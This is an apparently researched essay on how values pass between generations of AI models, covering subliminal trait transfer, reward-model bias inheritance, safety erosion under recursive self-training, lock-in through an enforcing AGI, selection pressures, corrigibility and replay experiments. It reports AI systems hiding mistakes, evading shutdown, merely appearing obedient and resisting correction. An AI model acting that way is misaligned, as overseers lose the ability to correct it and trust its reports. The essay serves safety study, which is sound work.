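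A little algebra suggests why a shared starting model matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small change Δ. On a given prompt, the teacher's output then shifts by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A small training step that reduces the student's squared error moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

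Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, and the overlap becomes (KΔ) · (JΔ), which can be negative.

Suppose that raising a certain weight by 1 increases the teacher's preference for owls and also raises its score for the number 7 by 0.5. A student with the same starting weights will learn to favour 7 partly by raising that weight, which will also slightly increase its preference for owls. In another model, raising the corresponding weight might reduce the score for 7, so learning the same numbers would lower that weight.

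*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that an instruction to the teacher works much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, though the instruction doesn't change its weights. The student then learns to reproduce that vector. Vectors taken from one model helped predict that model's text more reliably than they helped predict another model's. Traits that such a vector couldn't produce, like a love of raccoons, didn't transfer.

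### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. The effect depended on context. One student trained and tested with the same standard opening instruction named wolves about 50% of the time, but this fell to 13%, not far above the original 9%, when the test left out the instruction. Transfer also depended on LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many directions of change it can make. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

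Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. They chose the best learning rate separately for each rank, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% when all its weights were trained. But penalties on large changes, or more varied data, produced strong transfer in high-rank students that had barely shown it. To produce transfer, training all the weights took orders of magnitude more data than training a rank-2 add-on. Feng and colleagues suspect that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that these express the teacher's preference more strongly.

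Their evidence is more convincing on this point because methods other than LoRA produced the same effect. It also shows that training all the weights is a weaker safeguard than the results of Nief's team suggested, because the preference can still transfer with enough data. However, most of these experiments concern harmless tastes. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the version with an instructed teacher worked well in only one of four models and failed for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans". The transferred trait can also spread. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on one colour preference raised the student's preference for related colours.

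Political and religious opinions can pass between model families. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to lean towards one group's answers in opinion surveys, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, including one of school mathematics. Student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, trained only on those answers, shifted towards their teachers' opinions. The Qwen student shifted least, so using a different base model gives partial protection at best. Some transfer between families may depend on faint traces of meaning in the text. Feng and colleagues consider this the likely explanation in a related experiment with ordinary written answers.

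### When the predecessor is the grader

A model can influence its successor through a reward model, even if it writes none of the training data. Developers often use a reward model to score a new model's answers during training, and they usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between the values favoured by reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on both bases and controlled for the source and amount of data. Two companies that built reward models on different bases could therefore collect identical human judgements and still train their models towards somewhat different values.

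Graders also favour student models whose training data came from a model related to the grader. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias with a score that averaged 19.3% when a model derived from the grader had written the data, 8.9% when the writer and the grader only belonged to the same family, and 2.8% when they came from different families. If each generation grades the next, a harmless quirk could keep earning extra reward because the grader shares it. A grader that many companies share would, like any borrowed component, make their models more alike.

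### Can a fresh start remove old values?

People can write a specification without copying any of a model's hidden traits, but training on it requires examples and grades. If the old model produces these, its interpretation of the specification becomes part of the successor's training. The cleanest test would be to train two models with different histories on the same specification, with only humans or unrelated models producing the examples and grades, and check whether the two models' values converge.

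Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes fairly close, with survey answers in place of a specification. They used questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers, and trained eleven versions of a model whose share of Democratic answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version again on mixtures of the two parties' answers:

| Method of further training | Effect on an existing preference |
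|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | A roughly balanced mixture removed it, whatever the starting point |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | A balanced mixture left it largely in place; removing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers |
| Sequences that included GRPO | For some starting points, no mixture restored balance |

Training a model to imitate new examples can therefore remove more of an old leaning than methods that adjust its existing behaviour. But imitation also exaggerated any imbalance in the new examples.

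Models with the same final leaning could also differ in how firmly they held it. After three stages of training, versions that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers gave up 83% of their Democratic answers when the researchers trained them in the opposite direction. Versions that had been Democratic from the first stage gave up 28%. After two stages, the gap was much smaller, 37% compared with 26%.

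None of this is entrenchment like that found in ancient proteins, where undoing an early change broke something that had come to depend on it. In these experiments, the models' general abilities didn't vary systematically with the opinions they had learned, which suggests the abilities didn't depend on those opinions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that researchers could misalign and realign models repeatedly, although the results were sensitive to minor features of the training data. Values in today's models can resist some kinds of retraining, but they don't yet look permanent.

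### Safety over many rounds

When a model trains on its own output, small changes can accumulate. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes experiments in which a model learned in each round to imitate what it would have written with a harmless extra cue, such as a word of praise. The updated model then became the teacher for the next round. The models at first refused or safely answered every harmful request in a small training set, but they became less safe over many rounds. In the worst cases, their rate of compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from under a third to more than nine-tenths. Their performance on control tasks such as mathematics stayed intact, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the change.

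Neither training on randomly chosen harmless requests nor a cue telling the model not to help had this effect. The result shows that repeated self-training can erode safety, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported results from the training stage at which each model scored worst, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

Agents that learn from experience can become less safe even without retraining. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents worked in simulated households and on the web, and saved their experiences in memory. The success rate of attacks on them rose soon after they began to learn, then levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that agents trust their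 own past experience too much, and that ordinary safety training may be too shallow to survive this kind of learning. If the harm comes from an agent's memory, deleting the memory should undo it, but would also erase any useful lessons stored there.

### Stated values and actions

The agents failed in what they did, but much of the evidence on values comes from asking models questions, and a model's answers can differ from its actions. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six, even after more than 100 rewrites in one run. Because the models' weights never changed, these values may have come from the same underlying model at each rewrite instead of being inherited from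 the previous prompt. The study also measured only what the prompts contained, not whether the models acted on it.

Direct questions can also miss a trait that appears in other tasks. In the subliminal learning experiments by Feng and colleagues, many student models answered "Qwen", the name of their own model family, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in everyday tasks such as telling a short story. Liu and colleagues found that shifts in survey answers didn't consistently match scores on tests of social bias, so even two tests of what a model says can point to different values. The refusal tests used by Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring behaviour, since refusing a request is an action, but they cover only one kind of decision in short conversations.

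## Would lineages with different values stay different?

If two of today's models differ in their values, the difference could last for hundreds of generations of successors or vanish within ten. Nobody has followed values through that many redesigned models, so the existing answers come from arguments and simple mathematics. Some researchers expect early values to persist. Others expect lineages to become more alike, either because competition rewards the same traits everywhere or because systems that accept correction, or reflect carefully, arrive at the same values. Small errors in passing on values might also accumulate until a lineage's original values no longer affect its later ones.

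### How quickly errors erase the past

Suppose the systems in a lineage have one of two values. Those with value A tell users about their mistakes, and those with value B hide them. In each generation, a system with value A accidentally produces a successor with value B with probability p, and the reverse happens with probability q. If a is the probability that the current system has value A, the probability for its successor is

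a′ = (1 − p)a + q(1 − a) = q + (1 − p − q)a.

Suppose one lineage starts with A and another starts with B. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the lone q, so each generation multiplies the difference between their probabilities by 1 − p − q.

| p | q | Difference left after 50 generations | Generations until half is left | Long-run probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 8% | 14 | 0.60 |
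| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 95% | 693 | 0.50 |

Lineages can hold different values even when their founders' values have almost no remaining influence. With the higher error rates, two lineages that both began with A have a 47% chance of holding different values after 50 generations, compared with 49% for two that began with different values. With the lower rates, the figures are 5% and 95%, so whether two lineages differ depends almost entirely on whether their founders did.

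The main objection to this picture is that engineers can prevent copying errors. Even in cells, proofreading and repair cut the error rate of DNA copying at least a hundredfold, from about 1 letter in 100,000 (Boudry and Friederich, 2024, *The Selfish Machine?*). Computers can do better. If each of three stored copies of a model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, a majority vote gets that bit wrong only about three times in a trillion.

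But a successor is rarely an exact copy. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation among AI systems will come mostly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Deliberate changes seem far more likely. Retraining can change a model's values even if every file is copied perfectly, so the rates p and q depend mainly on how well training preserves values. Nobody has measured those rates over many generations. Errors may also go mostly in one direction. For example, some models that were repeatedly trained on their own output became steadily less safe, which corresponds to a p much larger than q.

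### When learners forget their teachers

Many successors learn partly from examples their predecessor wrote. Cognitive scientists study a similar process, called iterated learning, to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents*, proved that in some chains of learners, the first teacher's influence disappears completely and the learners settle on expectations they all share.

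Each learner in their model begins with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any examples. It then sees examples d from its teacher, updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, and picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, P(h | d). Finally, it produces examples for the next learner.

To see why the chain settles on the prior, suppose that the teachers' hypotheses already follow it. The examples then appear with exactly the frequencies P(d) that the learners expect, so the probability that a student picks h is

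Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The students' hypotheses follow the prior too, and so do those of every later generation. If every hypothesis has some chance of eventually leading to every other, a chain that starts anywhere else will move towards the same distribution.

Suppose that all learners give value A a prior probability of 0.7, and that each example points to the teacher's actual value 90% of the time:

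| Examples per generation | Chance of switching from A to B | Chance of switching from B to A | Initial difference left after ten generations | Long-run probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 70% | 0.7 |

More examples make the chain forget more slowly, but they don't change where it ends up.

In an AI lineage, the closest thing to a prior is how a new model tends to behave before it learns from its predecessor, which depends largely on pretraining. If a company started from the same base model in each generation and trained it on only a small set of the previous model's answers, its lineage might drift back towards the base model's habits. If two companies did this with different base models, their lineages would drift towards different habits and could stay different forever, even though neither kept the values of its first model.

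The theorem assumes a fixed prior, but a successor that inherits its predecessor's weights also inherits its expectations, so the prior is no longer fixed. Examples may carry more information about the teacher than people can see in them, as in subliminal learning. The result also changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. With one example per generation and a prior of 0.7 for A, such learners would follow the example, and A's long-run probability would be 0.5. With a prior of 0.95, they would choose A whatever the example showed.

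### Can people make early values last?

Philosophers who think about the very long term face a version of the drift argument called the washing-out objection. It holds that the effects of almost anything people do now will fade over thousands or millions of years, with human extinction as the usual exception. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill tries to answer this objection. That requires showing that some effects could easily have gone otherwise, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and will predictably change how good that future is.

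History seems to favour the objection, since even powerful regimes and religions have changed or disappeared. MacAskill replies that the causes of these changes may end, much as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always settles in one slot. In the past, rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Future technology might remove all these limits. Digital minds need not age, and designers could choose the preferences of new beings. People might also be able to edit their own preferences, including how much they want to keep them.

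Fewer disruptions would also help early values survive. A society that had discovered nearly everything it could would face no new inventions that upset the balance of power. A single world government would have no foreign rivals.

The most detailed mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. It involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. As MacAskill summarises it, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could take four steps:

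1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later AGIs still have the same goals.

A government would not need all of this at the start. It might be secure for only 10 years but use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works indefinitely depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at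 10% and halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

The same arithmetic applies to values in a lineage. If the error rates start at 0.02 and 0.03 but halve in each generation, about 90% of the initial difference between two lineages lasts forever. So early values could persist even if developers are bad at preserving them today, as long as developers get better at it quickly enough.

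The fourth step looks like the weakest for a line of self-improving systems, because the original AGI would have to notice a change of values in a successor that might be far more capable than itself. Today's models can score alike on safety tests and still react very differently to further training, so the check would need much better tools than developers now have. MacAskill expects advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to make such checks possible in principle. An unaltered old model also preserves only its own values, and people would have to keep preferring its judgement to that of its better-performing descendants.

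MacAskill isn't certain that any of this will happen, but guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, asked whether natural selection would decide between immortal institutions with conflicting values. The full paper contains a partial answer. Rivals could coexist indefinitely, each keeping whatever it held at the start, if defending territory is much easier than conquering it, as might be true of distant star systems. Otherwise, competition would continue, and some values might do better in it than others.

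### What competition rewards and what it ignores

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will shape AI systems more than their designers' wishes will. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures and data that worked well.

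Hendrycks expects certain traits to spread whatever a lineage's starting point. He predicts that systems will spread if they are useful or only seem useful, that those that are hard to switch off will outlast others, and that those that gain resources and influence will have more ways to spread. Companies also copy successful rivals, as Microsoft did when it replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Hendrycks writes that as AIs take over the design of new AIs, "the intentions of the original human design will quickly become irrelevant."

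The argument draws on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of any trait z changes in one generation:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here w is the number of successors a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much successors differ from their parent. The first term measures selection, which depends on how the trait covaries with success. The second measures change during transmission, such as from copying errors or retraining.

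Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling them only not to get caught. Suppose that half of all agents have the second, weaker rule, and that they leave 2% more successors because they have more options. Without correction, selection raises their share by about 0.5 percentage points in the first generation, and to 88% after 100 generations. But if people find and retrain just 1% of the successors that have the weaker rule, transmission lowers the share by about 0.5 points, which cancels the first generation's increase. Retraining 2% in every generation would eventually eliminate the weaker rule. Fairly light correction can therefore offset a modest advantage, provided that people can tell which systems to correct.

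Boudry and Friederich object that the three conditions guarantee selection but don't determine which traits it favours. Animal breeding meets them too, and breeders have often selected for docility. Companies choose AI systems with some foresight, and their customers may want obedient ones, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich add that designed changes and borrowing between lineages make AI a less typical case of Darwinian evolution. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

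This objection weakens the prediction of selfishness more than the prediction of convergence. If all customers want obedient systems, lineages will converge on obedience, or on appearing obedient if customers can't tell the difference. Harris's result on deception illustrates the risk that systems will only appear obedient.

Values that don't affect success have zero covariance with w, so differences produced by the lineages' histories can persist, as differences in bacterial cell size largely did on maltose. Even large differences in values could survive this way. For example, one lineage's ultimate goal might be to fill the galaxy with music, and another's to fill it with mathematics. If both spent the first thousand years gathering energy and materials, competition during that time would favor neither.

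According to a well-known argument in AI safety, lineages with different values would behave alike because self-preservation helps with almost any goal. As Stuart Russell puts it in a line quoted in Quillette, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry considers this argument weaker than the one from natural selection because it depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are linked. Even if it is right, only the systems' ways of reaching their goals would converge, and the goals themselves could remain as different as before.

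Systems have to act on some values before the competition is over. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays in a demanding job. If unconscious workers turned out to be cheaper, competition might eliminate consciousness. Carlsmith worries more generally that systems with good values could lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Suppose that acting on a value lowers a lineage's growth factor by 1% in every generation. Its size relative to a rival without this handicap falls to 37% of the starting ratio after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. Long competition would therefore remove aims that systems have to act on all the time, but preserve differences between aims they can postpone.

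### Systems that help to correct their successors

Lineages could also converge because their members try to fix mistakes in their own values. An AI system is corrigible if it helps people notice and correct its faults, for example by staying honest with them and letting them switch it off. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to make its successors more corrigible and better aligned with what people want.

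Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a system with a slightly distorted version of human values would pass on the distortion. A corrigible system would instead want its successor to share its overseer's preferences, even if it didn't fully understand them. It would need to know only that the overseer would like any misunderstanding to shrink. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy to learn, since a system doesn't need a detailed model of human psychology to predict that people want the off button to work. Corrigibility would therefore have a broad basin of attraction, meaning that many different starting points would lead towards the same outcome. Christiano compares a lineage of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path.

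A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let e be the distance between a system's values and its overseer's preferences. If each generation corrects half of the distance but adds a new error of 0.02, then

e′ = 0.5e + 0.02.

A lineage that starts at e = 0.40 and one that starts at e = 0.10 will both be at about 0.04 after ten generations. Without correction, they would be at 0.60 and 0.30, as far apart as when they started.

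The formula assumes that the willingness to accept correction never disappears, which is the main point of dispute. A lineage could lose it through the same training errors that distort other values, and a system that no longer wanted correction would have no reason to help restore it. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system really wants correction or just behaves as if it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, has argued that a system could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how a system reasons, rather than being a separate principle it could reconsider. He also concedes that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes to a mind would knock a lineage out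 of the ravine.

Even if Christiano is right, each corrigible lineage would converge on its own overseer's preferences. Two companies or governments that want different things would end up with different systems, and neither lineage would have failed. The outcome would depend on who the overseer is instead of on the first system's values.

It also conflicts with some methods for making values last. In the comments on Christiano's post, readers discuss an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. If either party could correct the AI at will, the other would have no reason to trust it. One suggestion was to let a court correct the AI, but that leaves the question of how to set up the court. An AGI that enforces a permanent constitution would similarly have to resist correction by later generations, including those with good reasons to change the constitution.

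### Does reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Lineages that start with different values and overseers might still agree after enough thought. Many people believe that their values would improve if they knew more and reasoned better. Some philosophers go further and hold that what is valuable for a person just is what that person would value after ideal reflection. If all careful thinkers reached the same conclusions, a lineage's early values would matter only until its members had thought hard enough.

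Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that reflection leads to a single set of values. The order in which someone learns things could affect which values they end up with, even if they eventually learn everything. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors in logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this and is deciding whether to read the novel might regard it as brainwashing, but would see it as a source of insight after reading it.

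Two systems can hear the same moral arguments and still disagree because they heard them in a different order. Suppose each system accepts any plausible moral argument unless it conflicts with one it has already accepted. One argument is that only pleasure and pain matter, and another is that keeping promises matters for its own sake. A system that hears the argument about pleasure first will reject the one about promises, and a system that hears them in the opposite order will do the reverse. This is the same kind of path dependence as in the example program, where the first repair determined which version the developers ended up with.

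A better method of reflection might weigh both arguments together. But a system has to choose that method using the values it already has, and different starting values could favour different methods. A system's later approval of its method isn't enough to justify it either. Carlsmith argues that such approval is too easy to come by, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could also come to endorse the brainwashing.

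Carlsmith allows for partial agreement. For example, few reflective versions of a person would devote everything to making helium, even if they disagreed about much else. Agreement also seems more likely if there are moral facts that careful reasoners can discover, as there are facts in physics. In that case, the order of the arguments might matter less in the long run. But an AI system that understood those facts perfectly might still pursue other goals if it didn't care about them. Reflection also can't make lineages converge if their members never reflect. MacAskill worries that a dictator would have little reason to reflect, because they would never have to face opposing arguments.

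### Four facts that the answers depend on

These views are less opposed than they first appear, because each could be right about different traits or under different conditions. The disagreement is largely about four facts:

| Fact | Early differences last longer if | Early differences fade sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Developers can check a successor's values and restore lost ones | Each generation learns afresh from a few examples |
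| Strength of competition | One developer dominates, or rivals can't displace each other | Many developers compete for the same customers and chips |
| Effect of values on scores | Neither tests nor customers respond to the difference | One value costs resources or wins more of them |
| Number of independent lineages | Many developers use separate base models, data and graders | Most developers build on the same few models |

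The copying accuracy needed to preserve a difference in values depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years. Hendrycks suggests that millions or even billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. For half of an initial difference to survive a million generations, p + q would have to be below about 0.0000007. If developers replaced their models only once a year, half of the difference would survive for about a century even if p + q were ten thousand times higher. Self-improvement could therefore erase early values much faster than ordinary development does, unless it also makes copying more accurate.

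How competition affects a value depends on both the strength of the competition and how much the value affects scores. Weak competition can remove a value that greatly reduces success, but even intense competition has no effect on one that never affects it. Suppose one system in 100 has a value that lets it leave 2% more successors than the others. That value will spread to half the population in about 230 generations. With an advantage of 0.01%, it would take about 46,000 generations, and over that time even small copying errors could easily matter more than selection.

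The more independent lineages there are, the more variety there is to preserve or select from. If each lineage has a 10% chance of developing a certain trait, the chance that at least one develops it is 27% with three lineages and 96% with 30. Traits that competition favours are therefore more likely to appear when there are many lineages. With a single dominant developer, there may be no competition. Hendrycks tells a deliberately optimistic story in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies the whole world with AI, so its researchers' intentions shape almost every system. MacAskill's dominant power with its permanent constitution is in a similar position, and nothing in either arrangement ensures that the controlling values are good.

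Counting companies can overstate the number of independent lineages. If ten lineages each have a 60% chance of ending with value A, and their histories are independent, the chance that all ten end with the same value is only 0.6%. If the ten companies shared a base model and a grader, that chance could be much higher.

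## How could dependence on history be measured and reduced?

If ten companies' AI systems all hide their mistakes, competition may have led each system to do so separately, or all ten may have inherited the habit from one base model. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that finding the same failure in several descendants doesn't show how it arose. Biologists distinguish between such explanations by rerunning evolution, using three experimental designs that can be adapted to AI.

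### Copies of one system

A parallel replay starts several copies of one checkpoint, a saved version of a model or agent, and lets each improve separately. Every copy should have the same tools, permissions, tasks and computing budget, so that only chance differs between them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive improvement as gains that continue across generations under one fixed outer system, evaluator, boundary and work rule, and these four are also good things to hold fixed in a replay. If the lineages can edit their own graders, researchers also need a separate grader that no lineage can change. Otherwise a score might rise only because the grader had become more lenient.

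The order of the tasks matters too. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested web-browsing agents that save lessons from each task in a memory, running each setting three times. Adding the memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because early luck affects what an agent remembers. In the benchmark's usual order, starting with easy tasks, one memory method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered it by 4.5 points.

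Repeating a run exactly may be impossible, in which case researchers have to compare groups of runs. *MetaShare* (2026) describes five complete searches from the same initial agent. Each version of the system faced the same five sets of random conditions, which makes differences between versions less likely to be luck, but the runs still could not be replayed exactly.

### Restarting from saved ancestors

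The second design, an analytic replay, shows when an outcome became likely. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved 1,000 populations of small programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three populations found a perfect solution, and more than half stalled after classifying 75% of the training cases correctly. For each of the three, the researchers restarted 100 copies from every generation before the solution appeared.

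In one population, the chance of eventually succeeding rose from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. In another, the chance rose from 5% to 62% while the best score increased by only one point. A harmful outcome in an AI lineage could likewise become probable before results on any test of current behaviour get worse, although these were tiny programs that evolved for only 200 generations.

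Suppose a lineage starts hiding its mistakes at generation 40. Researchers restart ten copies from generation 10 and ten from generation 20, and run them all to generation 40. If one of the copies from generation 10 and seven of those from generation 20 hide mistakes, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Something between generations 10 and 20 probably made the outcome more likely, and restarts from generations 12, 14, 16 and 18 could narrow down when it happened.

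Researchers can look for the cause of a later outcome by changing one thing in a saved ancestor and running it again. *ReplayLens* (2026) did something similar with an agent's records. The agent started with the scores of eight past trials, ran three more experiments and submitted a final design. Reassigning the old scores among the trials changed both its first new experiment and its final design. An agent's records are therefore part of its history, and they are much easier to alter than its weights.

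### Measuring values

In the third design, researchers put different founders through the same improvement process and compare their descendants' values. They should measure these values through actions as well as statements. For example, they could make a tool return a known error and count how often the agent tells its user. They should never use these measures to select lineages.

Models' answers to questions about values can be unreliable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models trade-offs between moral principles. In 8 of 30 sets, reversing the order of the trade-offs changed whether a model's choices were consistent enough to form a ranking. Researchers should therefore ask each question in both orders and in several wordings.

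Reliable answers aren't enough either, because models can agree about morality and still act differently, as the title of *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) suggests. In that paper, ten models gave very similar answers to a values questionnaire in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.95.

An average can also hide a split within one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined choices about whom to sacrifice in an accident. One model's choices fitted a mixture of two patterns. The main one spared children and pregnant women over doctors and executives, and the other, with a weight of 26%, reversed that preference. Researchers should therefore keep all the answers as well as the average.

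Finally, they should compare each generation with the founder, as *SAHOO* (2026) does, as well as with its parent. If a value score falls by 0.01 per generation and an alarm sounds only when a model's score differs from its parent's by 0.02, the score can fall by 0.5 over 50 generations without triggering the alarm.

### Four founders, five runs each

Suppose four agents from different developers go through the same improvement process, with five runs each. After 30 generations, researchers measure the share of its own mistakes that each final agent reports. The numbers are invented:

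| Founder | Scores of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63, 0.75, 0.77, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.43, 0.43, 0.53, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.31, 0.36, 0.36, 0.46, 0.56 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.14, 0.24, 0.34, 0.34, 0.39 | 0.29 |

The variance among the five runs is 0.01 for every founder. This is the effect of chance. The variance of the four means is 0.042, but some of that is chance too, because a mean of five runs still varies by luck. Subtracting this part gives the variance between founders:

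0.042 − 0.01/5 = 0.04.

History therefore accounts for

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 80%

of the total variance. In other words, the choice of founder explains most of the differences in how often the final agents report mistakes.

The 80% doesn't show whether the founders became more alike. If the variance between them was 0.16 at the start, the typical difference has halved, but if it was 0.04, the typical difference hasn't changed. The percentage also doesn't show whether the differences are large. Variances of 0.0004 and 0.0001 also give 80%, although the founders would then typically differ by only about two percentage points. It doesn't show which feature of the founders mattered, or whether the effect would last another 30 generations.

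A founder's mean score can also be misleading. If three of its runs ended at 0.9 and two at 0.1, the mean would be 0.58, even though none of its descendants scored close to that.

Noise in the tests makes history look less important. If each score came from about 20 mistakes, luck in which mistakes the agent reported would alone produce a variance of about 0.01. The runs from each founder might then differ only by chance, and history would account for nearly all the real variation. Testing every final agent on two separate sets of mistakes would show how much of the variance is noise. In a related check, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reruns 1,929 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's saved test results six times each. That measures noise in the testing equipment, but not how differently the agent might have acted on another attempt.

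The estimate of 80% is also imprecise because it comes from only four founders. Under the usual statistical assumptions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 98%. With twenty founders and the same variances, the interval would be roughly 67% to 90%. Leaving founder A out of the example lowers the estimate from 80% to 55%. If founders B and C were built on the same base model, there would be fewer than four independent histories.

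### The closest studies so far

Stroganov's study of models rewriting their own system prompts has nearly this design, with six founders each run three times under each of three instructions. The value-related words in the final prompts overlapped more between runs of the same model (0.59 on average) than between runs of different models (0.48), where 1 would mean identical sets. The founder also affected when the rewriting stopped. Each of the two Claude models declared itself finished in all nine of its runs, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine.

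But the founders' influence could not fade, because their weights never changed. The words in a prompt may also have little effect on behaviour. In a blind comparison of 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, a judge could not reliably tell answers given before the rewrite from those given after it.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how often safeguards failed in 150 small models. They attributed 49% of the variance in failure rates to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the random seed of later training. The intervals around these estimates are wide (12% to 70% for the data), and the models were not self-improving. Neither study followed values through several generations of retrained models.

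### What the experiments would cost

The main Darwin run cost $22,000, so twenty runs at that price would cost $440,000. Restarts from later generations are cheaper because they have fewer generations left to run. For a lineage of 80 generations, running ten copies from each of generations 0, 20, 40 and 60 would cost as much as 25 full runs, or $550,000. Ferguson and Lalejini advise starting with a few widely spaced restarts and adding more where the outcome changes most.

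Simpler experiments could cost much less. The agents in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models used about $18,000 of computing over 800 agent-hours, which is enough time for twenty lineages of 40 agent-hours each. Pretraining a leading model twenty times is not feasible, so experiments on pretraining will have to use small models, and their results may not hold for large ones.

Ferguson and Lalejini saved money on storage by first running everything without detailed records, then reproducing the three interesting populations exactly from their random seeds. If exact replay is impossible, developers of AI agents have to save each ancestor as they go.

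### Keeping ancestors and running separate lineages

If a lineage goes wrong, developers can also use saved ancestors to return to a version from before the problem and continue from there. Coding agents with archives have recovered from harmful changes this way. A useful backup needs all the parts of a self-improving system that Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) list in *What Improves, Who Drives It*: the model, its memory and tools, its tasks and the mechanism that makes the improvements.

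Storing a backup is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up only two terabytes. The larger drawback of going back to one is losing every improvement made since, which a company with competitors may be unwilling to accept. Going back also doesn't undo the influence the later models have already had on other systems through their code and training data.

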